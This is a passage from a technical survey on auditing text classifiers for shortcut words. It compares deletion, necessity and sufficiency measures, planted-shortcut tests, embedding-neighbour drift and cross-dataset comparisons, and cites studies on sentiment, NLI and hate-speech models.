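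That success didn't carry over to LSTMs, an older type of network. There, the size of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-token rules, while gradient times input found every single-token shortcut. An auditor should therefore plant the shortcut in a classifier of the same type as the one under audit and use texts of similar length.

These three rules would not expose the main weakness of single deletion, because deleting any one of their tokens breaks the rule. A test should include a redundant pair, in which either token is enough to set the label even if the other is deleted. Brom and Weigang planted such a pair in Laya's training data, along with a token that worked alone and a pair that worked only together. Comparing each word's effect alone with the drop caused by deleting it from the full text classified the type of evidence with an F1 score of 0.773. The Shapley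 interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over subsets of the other words, scored 0.901.

The methods were scored only on the redundant pair because Laya had not learned the other rules in the expected form. Laya applied all three rules almost perfectly, but in the pair that was supposed to work only when both tokens were present, each token alone still moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4. High accuracy on planted texts therefore confirms that a model uses the tokens, but not that it combines them as the rule specifies.

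### Tracing a name through the model

Planted tokens that always determine the label are also easier to find than most natural shortcuts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic cue, actors' names, in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They replaced names in short extracts from film reviews so that one name appeared only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the extracts.

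When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "bad" actor's name into favourable reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor's name into unfavourable ones cut it from 70% to 33%. Accuracy on reviews with the misleading name still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time.

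To find out how the name affected the prediction, the researchers ran the model on the same review twice, once with the planted name and once with a neutral one. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the neutral run into the planted-name run and measured how much the label scores changed. The largest effects came from a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, and above all from the second head in layer 11. Early layers had added information to the name's internal representation, and these heads passed it on to the position where the model predicts the label.

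Copying this pathway's values from a "bad" actor run into a neutral run reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on favourable reviews, so the rest must have come through other routes. Switching off the main heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than a point.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this into a detection method called Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads that contribute most strongly towards a label, then multiplies each head's attention to a token by the label information the head extracts from that token. This requires one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for their version of LIME. The two methods ranked planted names above neutral ones about equally well, but the new method left a wider gap between the scores of planted and neutral names, which makes it easier to set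 a threshold. They did not compare it with plain deletion.

The method scores what each token contributes while the text is intact, so it might give high scores to two interchangeable names that both have a deletion drop of zero. Nobody has tested this. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only actors' names in GPT-2. When a model has processed a sentence properly, it may store the result at the final full stop, and the method would then flag the full stop instead of the words that mattered.

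## When a large drop signals a shortcut and when it signals evidence

A deletion drop measures how necessary a word is to the model's prediction. Whether a large drop indicates a fault depends on how necessary the word is to the correct label and whether the word alone is enough to determine that label.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He define both terms for the correct label, using ideas from the study of causation. Necessity is the probability that the label would change if something else stood in the word's place. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word to a text with another label would produce the label in question. For a word and a label y:

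necessity = P(label without the word ≠ y | the text has the word and label y)

sufficiency = P(label with the word = y | the text lacks the word and has another label)

The rest of the text stays fixed in both formulas, and the values for a word in general are averages over many texts.

A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment of a review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is favourable whoever directed the film, and adding his name to an unfavourable review doesn't make it favourable. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction between two sentences but rarely sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. But "The shop is not open" follows from "The shop is closed", even though it contains "not".

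Joshi and colleagues estimated necessity by having RoBERTa replace a cue with other words and then labelling the new texts themselves. They did not measure sufficiency. In a sample of 20 examples, necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for a punctuation mark. The 95% interval for 0.8 is about 0.58 to 0.92, so the sample is large enough to distinguish negation from punctuation but not from word overlap.

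Whether the correct label depends on a word also varies from text to text. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" with or without "not". A film title is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" it is the only clue to the writer's opinion. An auditor should therefore examine a sample of the texts containing a word before deciding whether it is generally a shortcut.

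Both definitions also apply to the model, with its prediction in place of the correct label. For example, the flip rate estimates how necessary a word is to the model's prediction. The audit then compares this with how necessary the word is to the correct label.

### The four cases

An auditor can sort the results of deleting words by checking whether each deletion changes the correct label and whether it changes the prediction.

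| | Prediction stays | Prediction moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays** | The model does not need the word here, and neither does the label | The model uses the word as a shortcut |
| **Correct label changes** | The model overlooks evidence | The model uses evidence, but may treat it as enough by itself |

"Spielberg directs a dull, slow film" is unfavourable with or without the name, but deleting the name reverses the toy classifier's prediction, so the name is a shortcut. The drop can also be small when it should be large. For example, Feng and colleagues deleted "Broncos" from a question about the Broncos, and their model still gave the same answer.

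The bottom-right case doesn't rule out a shortcut, although it is easy to misread it that way. Suppose a model predicts "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not" and ignores the first sentence. Deleting "not" from the sentences about the differential changes both the model's prediction and the correct label. A model that understood both sentences would also change its prediction, so deletion can't distinguish the two models.

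A large drop can also mislead when a text contains more than one piece of evidence, as many do. "The film is excellent and marvelous" is still favourable without "excellent", so if deleting the word lowers the model's confidence, the table seems to classify it as a shortcut even though it is evidence. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average effect of a favourable word on the correct label in Kindle reviews by comparing texts with and without it. The effect was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable words, and 0.239 when it had three more favourable words than unfavourable ones.

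One can tell whether a word is real evidence by judging it in a text with no other evidence. "The film is excellent" is favourable because of "excellent", while "The film is by Spielberg" expresses no opinion. A moderate fall in confidence is also reasonable when the deleted word is one of several pieces of real evidence, even though the label stays the same, but not when it is a name that carries no evidence.

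### Testing whether the model treats a word as enough

Deletion starts from texts that contain the word. To find out whether the model treats the word as sufficient, the auditor starts from texts that lack it and have the opposite label:

1. Collect texts without the word that have another correct label and that the model classifies correctly.
2. Insert the word where it fits naturally.
3. Have a person check whether the correct label has changed.
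4. Run the classifier and count the texts where the prediction switches to the word's usual label but the correct label does not.
5. Repeat with a control word, because any insertion may disturb the prediction.

The toy classifier gives "The plot is dull" a 0.23 probability of being favourable. It gives "The plot of Spielberg's film is dull" a probability of 0.86, although both sentences express the same opinion.

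For "not", the third step is essential. Adding "not" to a sentence that followed from the first usually creates a real contradiction, so the model is right to switch to "contradiction". The insertion is useful as a test when it doesn't create one. For example, "A man is sitting on a bench" neither implies nor contradicts "The man is tired" or "The man is not tired", so a model that switches to "contradiction" when "not" is added is relying on that word alone.

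A word that is real evidence can fail this test too. "Even costumes can't save this dull, slow film" scores −2.0 in the toy classifier. Adding "excellent" before "costumes" raises the score to 0.5 and changes the prediction to "favourable", although the review is just as unfavourable as before. "Excellent" is evidence of a favourable review, but the classifier gives it too much weight relative to the rest of the sentence.

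Accuracy on the counter-evidence group tests the same thing with texts that people actually wrote. Suppose 80 unfavourable reviews mention Spielberg and the classifier labels 32 of them favourable, an error rate of 40%. Of 800 unfavourable reviews that don't mention him, it labels 80 favourable, an error rate of 10%. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance (z = 7.7). Ravuru and Srivastava use this kind of comparison to screen patterns before testing them further.

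The comparison doesn't prove that the name caused the errors. Critics might be gentler with Spielberg's weaker films, which would make those reviews harder to classify even for a model that ignored his name. Insertion avoids this problem by keeping the rest of the text fixed, but it can produce sentences that nobody would write. If both tests flag the same word, neither weakness is likely to explain the result.

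Joshi and colleagues showed how much the choice of counter-evidence can matter. They trained two models on MNLI and tested how much each relied on word overlap, once with HANS and once with MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words also appeared in the first. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first.

| Model | HANS | MNLI pairs with high overlap |
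|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large seems to have a serious shortcut when tested on HANS, but only a minor one when tested on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues explain that changing the label while keeping the overlap means changing something else. HANS changes the label by using constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or sentences that begin with "Probably". A model can fail on these because it relies on overlap or because it never learned the construction.

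The same confusion can arise with "not", since a model may misread a double negative without relying on "not" by itself. Testing the model on the same constructions without the suspect cue helps separate the two explanations. If the model fails there too, the counter-evidence result is only weak evidence that it relies on the cue. For deployment decisions, counter-evidence from the kind of text the classifier will receive is more relevant than a set designed to be difficult.

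### Identity terms in hate-speech detection

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, compare "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". Only the first is hate speech, because hate speech must target a protected group. A good classifier should therefore need the word "women" to label that sentence as hate speech, but the word alone should not be enough, since most sentences that mention women are harmless.

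They trained six BERT classifiers and estimated how necessary and sufficient identity terms were to each one's predictions. For necessity, they replaced random sets of words that included the term and measured how often a hateful sentence was no longer classed as hateful. For sufficiency, they kept the term, replaced other words, and measured how often the classification stayed "hateful". The replacements came from a language model trained on harmless posts, so that they wouldn't add new hateful content. These were the results for a classifier trained on tweets labelled for hate speech:

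| Term | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions classed as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |

The two terms are about equally necessary to the model, so an auditor who relies on deletion could easily judge them equally sound. Only the sufficiency scores show that "Muslims" is nearly enough by itself for the model to predict hate speech. The pattern holds across all six classifiers. Over the 12 combinations of classifier and term, the false alarm rate on harmless mentions correlates at about 0.95 with sufficiency but only about 0.5 with necessity.

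Low necessity causes the opposite error. One classifier had necessity scores of 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It labelled 37% of complaints about objects as abusive, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Another classifier scored 0.96 and 0.97 for the same words and made no such errors.

How necessary an identity term should be depends on how the label is defined, because hate speech needs a protected target and abuse does not. Balkır and colleagues trained a hate speech classifier and an abuse classifier on each of three datasets. In five of the six comparisons, the identity term was less necessary to the abuse classifier. An auditor who doesn't know which definition the labellers used can't tell which behaviour is correct.

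Whether a large drop signals a shortcut also depends on what replaces the term. Changing "women" to "oranges" tests whether the model needs a protected target, while changing it to another protected group tests whether the model treats the groups alike, since the correct label should stay the same. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) applies the second test to four current language models, using 421 sentence templates that were identical for seven groups. Each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, was above 0.95 on the full test suite. Even so, one model, Hy4 Preview, changed its label on 10.5% of the hateful templates when only the group changed.

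Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For example, it missed "I really can't stand women like you" but classed the sentence as hateful when it named any other group. This is the shortcut case in the table, because changing the group changes the prediction but not the correct label, although here the error is a failure to recognise hate speech. False alarms, the more familiar problem, mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical apart from the group.

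Putting a definition in the prompt can change what a model counts as hateful. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that doing so reduced false positives. But when Wang and Song added a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women remained, so a model given the right definition may still apply it unevenly.

### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

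The four cases assume that some words are evidence and others are not. Gardner and colleagues reject that distinction for tasks that require understanding language. They call these tasks competency problems and define them as tasks in which no single word carries any information about the label. With two classes, this means

P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

By this standard, even the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is spurious. A competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the word's effect. The correlation reflects which words people tend to choose, and a model can exploit it without understanding how words combine.

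They also give a simple model of how such correlations enter a dataset. Suppose a collector draws texts from a balanced source, but discards an unfavourable text containing the word with probability r and draws again. The share of favourable texts among those with the word becomes 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the share rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance, but makes it easier for a statistical test to detect.

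The argument shows convincingly that almost no word is sufficient to determine a label, because almost any word can occur in a text with the opposite label. It is much less useful for deciding which dependence to correct, since it applies equally to "amazing" and "Spielberg". Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They object when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Most audits of working classifiers are concerned with accurate classification.

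They also make an exception for some cues that almost determine the answer. When the task is to decide which word a prepositional phrase attaches to, they don't count the combination of "have" and "of" as spurious, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic phrases. They excuse this strong correlation because of what they know about grammar. An auditor who accepts "amazing" as evidence uses knowledge of the language in much the same way.

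Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that the same reasoning applies to combinations of words. Suppose a training set has four texts, where "very good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "very bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Every word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs. If it learns that "very good" means favourable, it will misread "not very good". Context can change the meaning of a pair just as it can change that of a single word, so pairs would also have to count as spurious, and then longer combinations. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave a model nothing to learn.

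They also defend the use of default meanings. People rely on what a word usually implies unless the context overrides it, and a model that didn't would understand less. They make an exception for social biases, where there is good reason to discourage the default.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein replies to Gardner and colleagues with the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with favourable reviews. But another group of reviewers might easily dislike pizza, while hardly anyone uses "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

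He distinguishes two properties. A word is informative if knowing it is present changes the probability of a label. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word never changes the label. He builds a small artificial language to show that neither property determines whether the other holds. Its sentences are about pizza or sushi, and a number α from −1 to 1 sets the share of pizza sentences that are favourable, which is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza sentences are favourable, although swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes a label.

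A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose "was great", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" are equally common. The first two are favourable and the others unfavourable, so each word appears with each label half the time, and a test for correlation between individual words and labels would find nothing. But changing any one word, such as "was" to "wasn't", reverses the label.

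The example shows that correlation alone can't identify the words a model should ignore. It doesn't provide another automatic method, because Eisenstein decided in advance that the type of food has no effect on sentiment. With real text, somebody has to make that decision, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, similarly leave the analyst to decide whether a model may use a film's genre to predict sentiment, since the answer depends on the application.

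Joshi and colleagues take a position between these two. They define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its sufficiency, and admit that this may make every word in natural language spurious to some degree, which is close to the view of Gardner and colleagues. But they also divide spurious words by necessity. A model should ignore an irrelevant name, but it has to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. They found that removing information about word overlap from a model also lowered its accuracy, so the distinction affects how to repair a classifier.

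Cheng, Li and colleagues try to get necessity and sufficiency from labelled data instead of asking people. Their formulas compare texts that are alike except for the word. For a favourable word they simplify to

necessity = 1 − P(favourable | without the word) / P(favourable | with the word)

sufficiency = 1 − P(unfavourable | with the word) / P(unfavourable | without the word)

If 90% of texts with "excellent" are favourable and 50% of those without it are, its necessity is 0.44 and its sufficiency is 0.80. The same percentages would give "Spielberg" the same values, so the values can't distinguish a shortcut from evidence unless the comparison texts match in every other respect. The formulas also assume that a word never pushes the label in the opposite direction, an assumption that Cheng, Li and colleagues acknowledge may fail for "not", "never" and "hardly".

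Their results don't suggest that the formulas can replace human judgement. When the method used no human labels for words, 39% of the film-review words it flagged as spurious were ones that people had also judged spurious. Picking at random from the 264 judged words would give about 34%. With some human judgements to learn from, the method reached 46%.

### When deletion leaves no clear label

Deleting "excellent" from "An excellent film" leaves "A film", which is neither favourable nor unfavourable. For the four cases, this counts as a change in the correct label because the remaining text no longer supports the original label, even though it doesn't support the opposite label either.

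The way the auditor removes a word can determine whether the remaining text still has a label. Joshi and colleagues put a question mark beside "The differential will ____ grow", because the missing word could be "not" or "also". If the auditor closes the gap, the sentence becomes "The differential will grow", which follows from the sentence before it. People judging the labels should therefore see exactly the text the model received.

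A two-class classifier has to choose a class even for "A film", so whether its prediction flips is not very informative. The probability it gives the favourable class is more useful, and should fall to near the share of favourable texts in the data. If it stays at 0.99, the model is either overconfident on texts without evidence or relying on something else in the sentence.

Ordinary texts can also leave the label undetermined. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the classifier labelled the sentence favourable with 99.99% confidence. Three gradient-based methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

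One proposal is to let models abstain when the text doesn't settle the answer. A "can't tell" option is also useful for people judging whether a deletion changes the label. Without it, they have to guess, and an auditor might mistake their guesses for evidence about whether the label changed.

### Words that are evidence in one domain only

A word may also be evidence for opposite labels in different kinds of text. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2013) gives the example of "unpredictable", which is praise for a story but a complaint about a car's steering. Similarly, "go read the book" recommends the book in a book review but dismisses the film in a film review. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) treats such reversals as a major difficulty for classifiers that use fixed lists of sentiment words.

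In a film-review classifier, a large drop after deleting "unpredictable" may indicate sound evidence. If the same classifier is then used on car reviews, the word will cause wrong predictions, even though the model and its deletion drops are unchanged. The people who judge the labels should work with texts from the domain where the classifier will be used, and their verdict applies only to that domain.

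Whether a word is evidence or a shortcut depends on the task as much as the subject. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction, although both opinions could be equally helpful. "Great" is evidence in a sentiment classifier but probably a shortcut in this model. This is not certain, because enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful.

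A correlation that disappears in another domain is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but not proof of one. Cheng, Li and colleagues note that "and" correlates with favourable labels in film reviews but not in Kindle reviews. "Unpredictable" might show the same pattern between film and car reviews. But replacing "unpredictable" with "predictable" can reverse a film critic's verdict, while replacing "and" with a comma almost never will.

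## Checking suspect words against similar sentences and other datasets

An audit can flag hundreds of suspect words, and people have to decide which ones are shortcuts. Several checks use existing texts, or the model itself, to sort the words before anyone judges them. The table lists these checks roughly in order of effort.

| Check | What it needs | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | A published list of words that carry the label | Words whose meaning depends on the domain |
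| Matched sentences | Labelled texts and a language model to compare contexts | Words with few close matches |
| Embedding neighbours | The model's internal values before and after fine-tuning | Shortcuts the model learned in pretraining |
| Another dataset | Texts from another domain for the same task | Evidence specific to one domain, and shortcuts common to both |

The quickest check is to rule out suspect words that appear in a published list of valid evidence for the label. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) did this with a hate-speech lexicon. The most important remaining tokens in misclassified tweets included a full stop, "you", "@" and "the". The researchers then masked suspect tokens and counted how many predictions changed.

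Sentiment word lists miss words that matter only in one domain. Wang and Culotta combined two lists into one of about 7,800 words, but it lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a Kindle review. The combined list also couldn't distinguish the praise in "funny jokes" from the complaint in "This movie is a joke".

### Matched sentences

Wang and Culotta's own method looks for pairs of labelled sentences that are nearly the same except for the suspect word. For each sentence containing the word, it takes four steps:

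1. Take the five words before the suspect word and the five after it.
2. Have BERT convert this context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Find the most similar context in a sentence that doesn't contain the word.
4. Subtract the matched sentence's label from the original sentence's label, counting favourable as 1 and unfavourable as −1.

The average over all N sentences containing word w is its estimated treatment effect:

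τ_w = (1/N) · Σ (y_s − y_s*)

where y_s is the label of the original sentence and y_s* the label of its match. The result lies between −2 and 2. The calculation uses labels that people gave to real texts, so it estimates how necessary the word is to the correct label, not to the model's prediction.

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a favourable sentence and matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which came from an unfavourable one. This pair adds 2 to the total for "refreshing". The phrase "under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were favourable, so the pair adds nothing. If most pairs for "spielberg" add nothing, the name probably doesn't determine the label.

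The method matches only the nearest ten words, but the label depends on the whole sentence. Suppose 18 of 20 sentences mentioning Spielberg are favourable because he makes good films, while the matched sentences name other directors and are favourable half the time. The treatment effect is then 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, as large as for a genuine word with the same counts.

Wang and Culotta found spurious and genuine words with very similar treatment effects. They noticed that the genuine ones tended to have closer matches, perhaps because words like "refreshing" occur in common phrases. They therefore trained a second classifier to label words as spurious or genuine. Its inputs included the treatment effect, the similarity of the matches and the word's coefficient in the original classifier. For film reviews, average similarity had a larger weight (1.3) than the treatment effect (0.8).

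This word classifier needs words that people have labelled as spurious or genuine. Wang and Culotta used between 200 and 300 for each set of reviews and fewer for toxic language. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Texts | Labelled words | Trained on the same texts | Trained on the other texts for that task |
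|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

An auditor can reuse labelled words from one domain in another, usually with little loss in performance. Results for Kindle reviews and tweets were even better with words from the other dataset, though with so few words these differences may be due to chance. Many of the errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

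With a score of 0.66, the classifier puts about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to decide which words people should check first, but not to delete words automatically. In film reviews, removing words in this order still helped the counter-evidence groups more than removing them at random. This procedure produced the gains for film and Kindle reviews described at the start, as well as the losses where the shortcut had pointed to the right answer. For toxic language, accuracy on the counter-evidence group rose by up to 20% for comments and 30% for tweets.

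### Neighbours in the embedding space

Matching needs labelled sentences. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for shortcuts in the model's word embeddings instead. A pretrained model gives words with related meanings similar embeddings, so the neighbours of "movie" include "film" and "music". Fine-tuning can pull a shortcut word away from these neighbours and towards words that genuinely express the label.

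They demonstrated this by planting shortcuts in the training data. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative and every one containing "book" was positive, then fine-tuned RoBERTa. The neighbours of "movie" now included "disappointing" and "flawed", and those of "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable".

To measure the drift, Chew and colleagues give the model each word by itself and find its 100 nearest neighbours, before and after fine-tuning. They then run the neighbours through a reference classifier:

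spurious score = (1/K) · Σ |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|

where K is 100 and f is the reference classifier's probability for one of the two classes. Using a reference classifier trained on unfiltered reviews, they got an average change of 67.4 percentage points for "movie". When they trained the model itself on unfiltered reviews, the change was only 0.09 points. For "film", which they had not made into a shortcut, it was 0.03 points in both cases.

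Natural shortcuts showed the same pattern. In SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" changed from similar-looking names such as "rosenberg" to words like "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a set of online comments, the neighbours of "Canada" changed from other countries to insults, because 94% of the training comments that mentioned it were toxic.

With the planted words, ordinary fine-tuning gave 53.3% accuracy on unfiltered reviews that contained either word. Chew and colleagues prevented the drift by penalising changes to the pretrained model's parameters, and accuracy rose to 91.3%. A model trained on unfiltered data reached 95.6%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the drift causes the errors, because the penalty restricts everything the model learns.

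The method needs no second dataset, but it produces many false alarms. Human annotators agreed that 53% of the top 50 words were spurious for SST-2, 43% for the online comments and 40% for Amazon reviews. A neutral word can also move for good reason, if fine-tuning teaches the model that the word is evidence in a particular domain. Chew and colleagues note that the method can't detect bias already present in the pretrained model. It also can't be used on a prompted model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task, because there are no before and after versions to compare.

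In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) train one layer of class weights on top of a fixed embedding model. They then have a language model discard words related to the classes, and look for remaining words whose embeddings are much closer to one class's weights than to another's. This can reveal a shortcut even if the data contain no examples that contradict it.

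In notes from chest examinations, the method flagged "chest examination" as a sign that the patient had no disease. The share of diseased cases that the classifier recognised fell by about two percentage points when the phrase was added to every note. But in online comments, the words it flagged for the offensive class included "troll" and "hate", which are often real evidence. The filter did not remove them, so people still need to check the results.

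### Comparing two datasets

Shortcuts often come from a particular collection of texts. Spielberg's name may predict praise in film reviews, but it is unlikely to do so in restaurant reviews, whereas "excellent" should work in both. Wang and colleagues use this difference to separate the two kinds of word:

1. Run the classifier on texts from its own domain and rank the words by importance.
2. Run the same classifier on texts from another domain and rank the words again.
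3. Rescale both sets of importance scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. Subtract the second score from the first, and treat the words with the largest differences as suspects.

One study compared film reviews with Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of kitchen products with reviews of electronics. These comparisons don't require labels for the second dataset.

Comparing datasets wrongly flags some genuine words as shortcuts. For example, "delicious" is good evidence in a restaurant review but rare in film reviews. Wang and colleagues penalise the scores of rare words, so "delicious" looks important in the restaurant dataset and unimportant in the film dataset, as a shortcut would.

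To filter out suspect words that are not shortcuts, researchers replace each suspect with synonyms and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after. A classifier that relies on the meaning of "delicious" should treat "tasty" in much the same way, so they discard suspects for which accuracy hardly changes. "Bread" remained a suspect. In a complaint about a container that let bread go mouldy, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive, although the complaint was the same.

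The table gives the share of the top 50 words that human annotators confirmed as shortcuts after each step.

| Texts | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For film reviews, replacing synonyms found nearly all the confirmed words, and comparing datasets added only one. For kitchen products, comparing datasets was enough without replacing synonyms. Film and restaurant reviews differ so much that many genuine words appear in only one of them, while kitchen and electronics reviews share most of their words of praise and complaint. The best second dataset is therefore probably one with similar language but different brands, names and places.

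Synonym replacement introduces errors of its own. "Keep loaf I made fresh" is awkward English, so part of the change in the prediction may come from the wording. Wang and colleagues replaced "iPhone" with "ipod", which is a different product. A name like "Spielberg" has no true synonym. Counting changed predictions is safer than comparing accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out in the accuracy score.

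### Using deletion drops in the comparison

Wang and colleagues measure a word's importance by attention, which doesn't show how much the prediction depends on the word. Other measures, such as integrated gradients, can replace it. With integrated gradients, annotators confirmed 34% of the top 50 words as shortcuts for film reviews and 60% for Yelp, slightly more than with attention.

The auditor could also use deletion drops instead of attention, but would need to change the procedure, because a drop depends mainly on what the classifier has learned rather than on the text the word appears in. Deleting "Spielberg" would lower the toy classifier's log-odds by 3.0 even in a favourable restaurant review, so subtracting one dataset's drop from the other's would give zero.

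The auditor should instead train another classifier on the restaurant reviews and measure the drops in both classifiers. Suppose deleting "Spielberg" causes a drop of 3.0 in the film classifier and 0.1 in the restaurant classifier, while deleting "excellent" causes drops of 2.5 and 2.4. The difference is 2.9 for "Spielberg" and only 0.1 for "excellent", which makes "Spielberg" more suspect. This version requires labels for the second dataset, and the auditor should leave out words that are too rare there for the second classifier to learn.

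### What happened after removing the words

Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts that annotators had confirmed, in the training texts, the test texts or both. The accuracy gains in other domains were small. The largest was from 71.5% to 72.8%, for a kitchen-review classifier tested on film reviews after the shortcuts were masked in training. A film-review classifier's accuracy on electronics reviews fell from 84.3% to 84.1%.

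Masking during training corrected 24% of the original classifier's mistakes on kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut. But accuracy on all such reviews stayed at 99.15%, so the new classifier must have made about as many new mistakes as it fixed.

Another test used a dataset of surgeons' and physicians' biographies in which gender was a strong clue to occupation. Six of the ten words that the method ranked highest were gendered, such as "she" and "his". Masking shortcuts during training cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9. The gap shrank because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%, while accuracy for men fell only slightly. The classifier had probably relied on gender for many of its correct answers about women.

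### Shortcuts that datasets share

The main objection to comparing datasets is that a shortcut common to both will look like genuine evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the method assumes at least one dataset lacks the shortcut, which is rarely true if the datasets share a labelling procedure. SNLI and MNLI are an example. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that patterns left by the crowd workers who wrote the sentences were enough to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI correctly. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were strong signs of a contradiction. An auditor comparing two such datasets could find that negation matters in both and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses it properly.

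Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, found the same problem in hate speech from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They measured how strongly each token was associated with hate on each platform, then averaged the results. "RT", which marks a retweet, ranked third on Twitter but fell out of the top ten after averaging. "Jews", "women" and "black" stayed in the top ten because people on several platforms direct hate at these groups.

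These words did cause errors. A classifier trained on Twitter posts wrongly flagged 40.2% of the harmless Stormfront posts that mentioned such groups. When Ramponi and Tonelli replaced the identity words in the training data with a placeholder, the rate fell to 11.6%, but F1 also fell from 67.7 to 63.1.

In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of datasets with the same labels, then left out one dataset at a time. The resulting change in the associations between words and classes always matched the missing dataset better than any other. Datasets therefore leave distinctive traces in a model, which is why comparing them can reveal shortcuts, but the comparison can miss shortcuts that the datasets share.

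In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. They ranked the models by how little they relied on known shortcuts, and separately by their accuracy on various datasets. The ranking by accuracy on the models' original dataset correlated at 0.70 with the shortcut ranking. The correlation was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, two of the five outside datasets. An outside dataset can therefore be worse than the original one for finding the model that relies least on shortcuts.

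Shared shortcuts explain only part of this. Models trained on TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts almost five times as much as models trained on the original dataset. Even so, accuracy on TriviaQA was among the best predictors of which models used them. Štefánik and colleagues tested overall accuracy, not the importance of individual words, so their results support the objection only indirectly.

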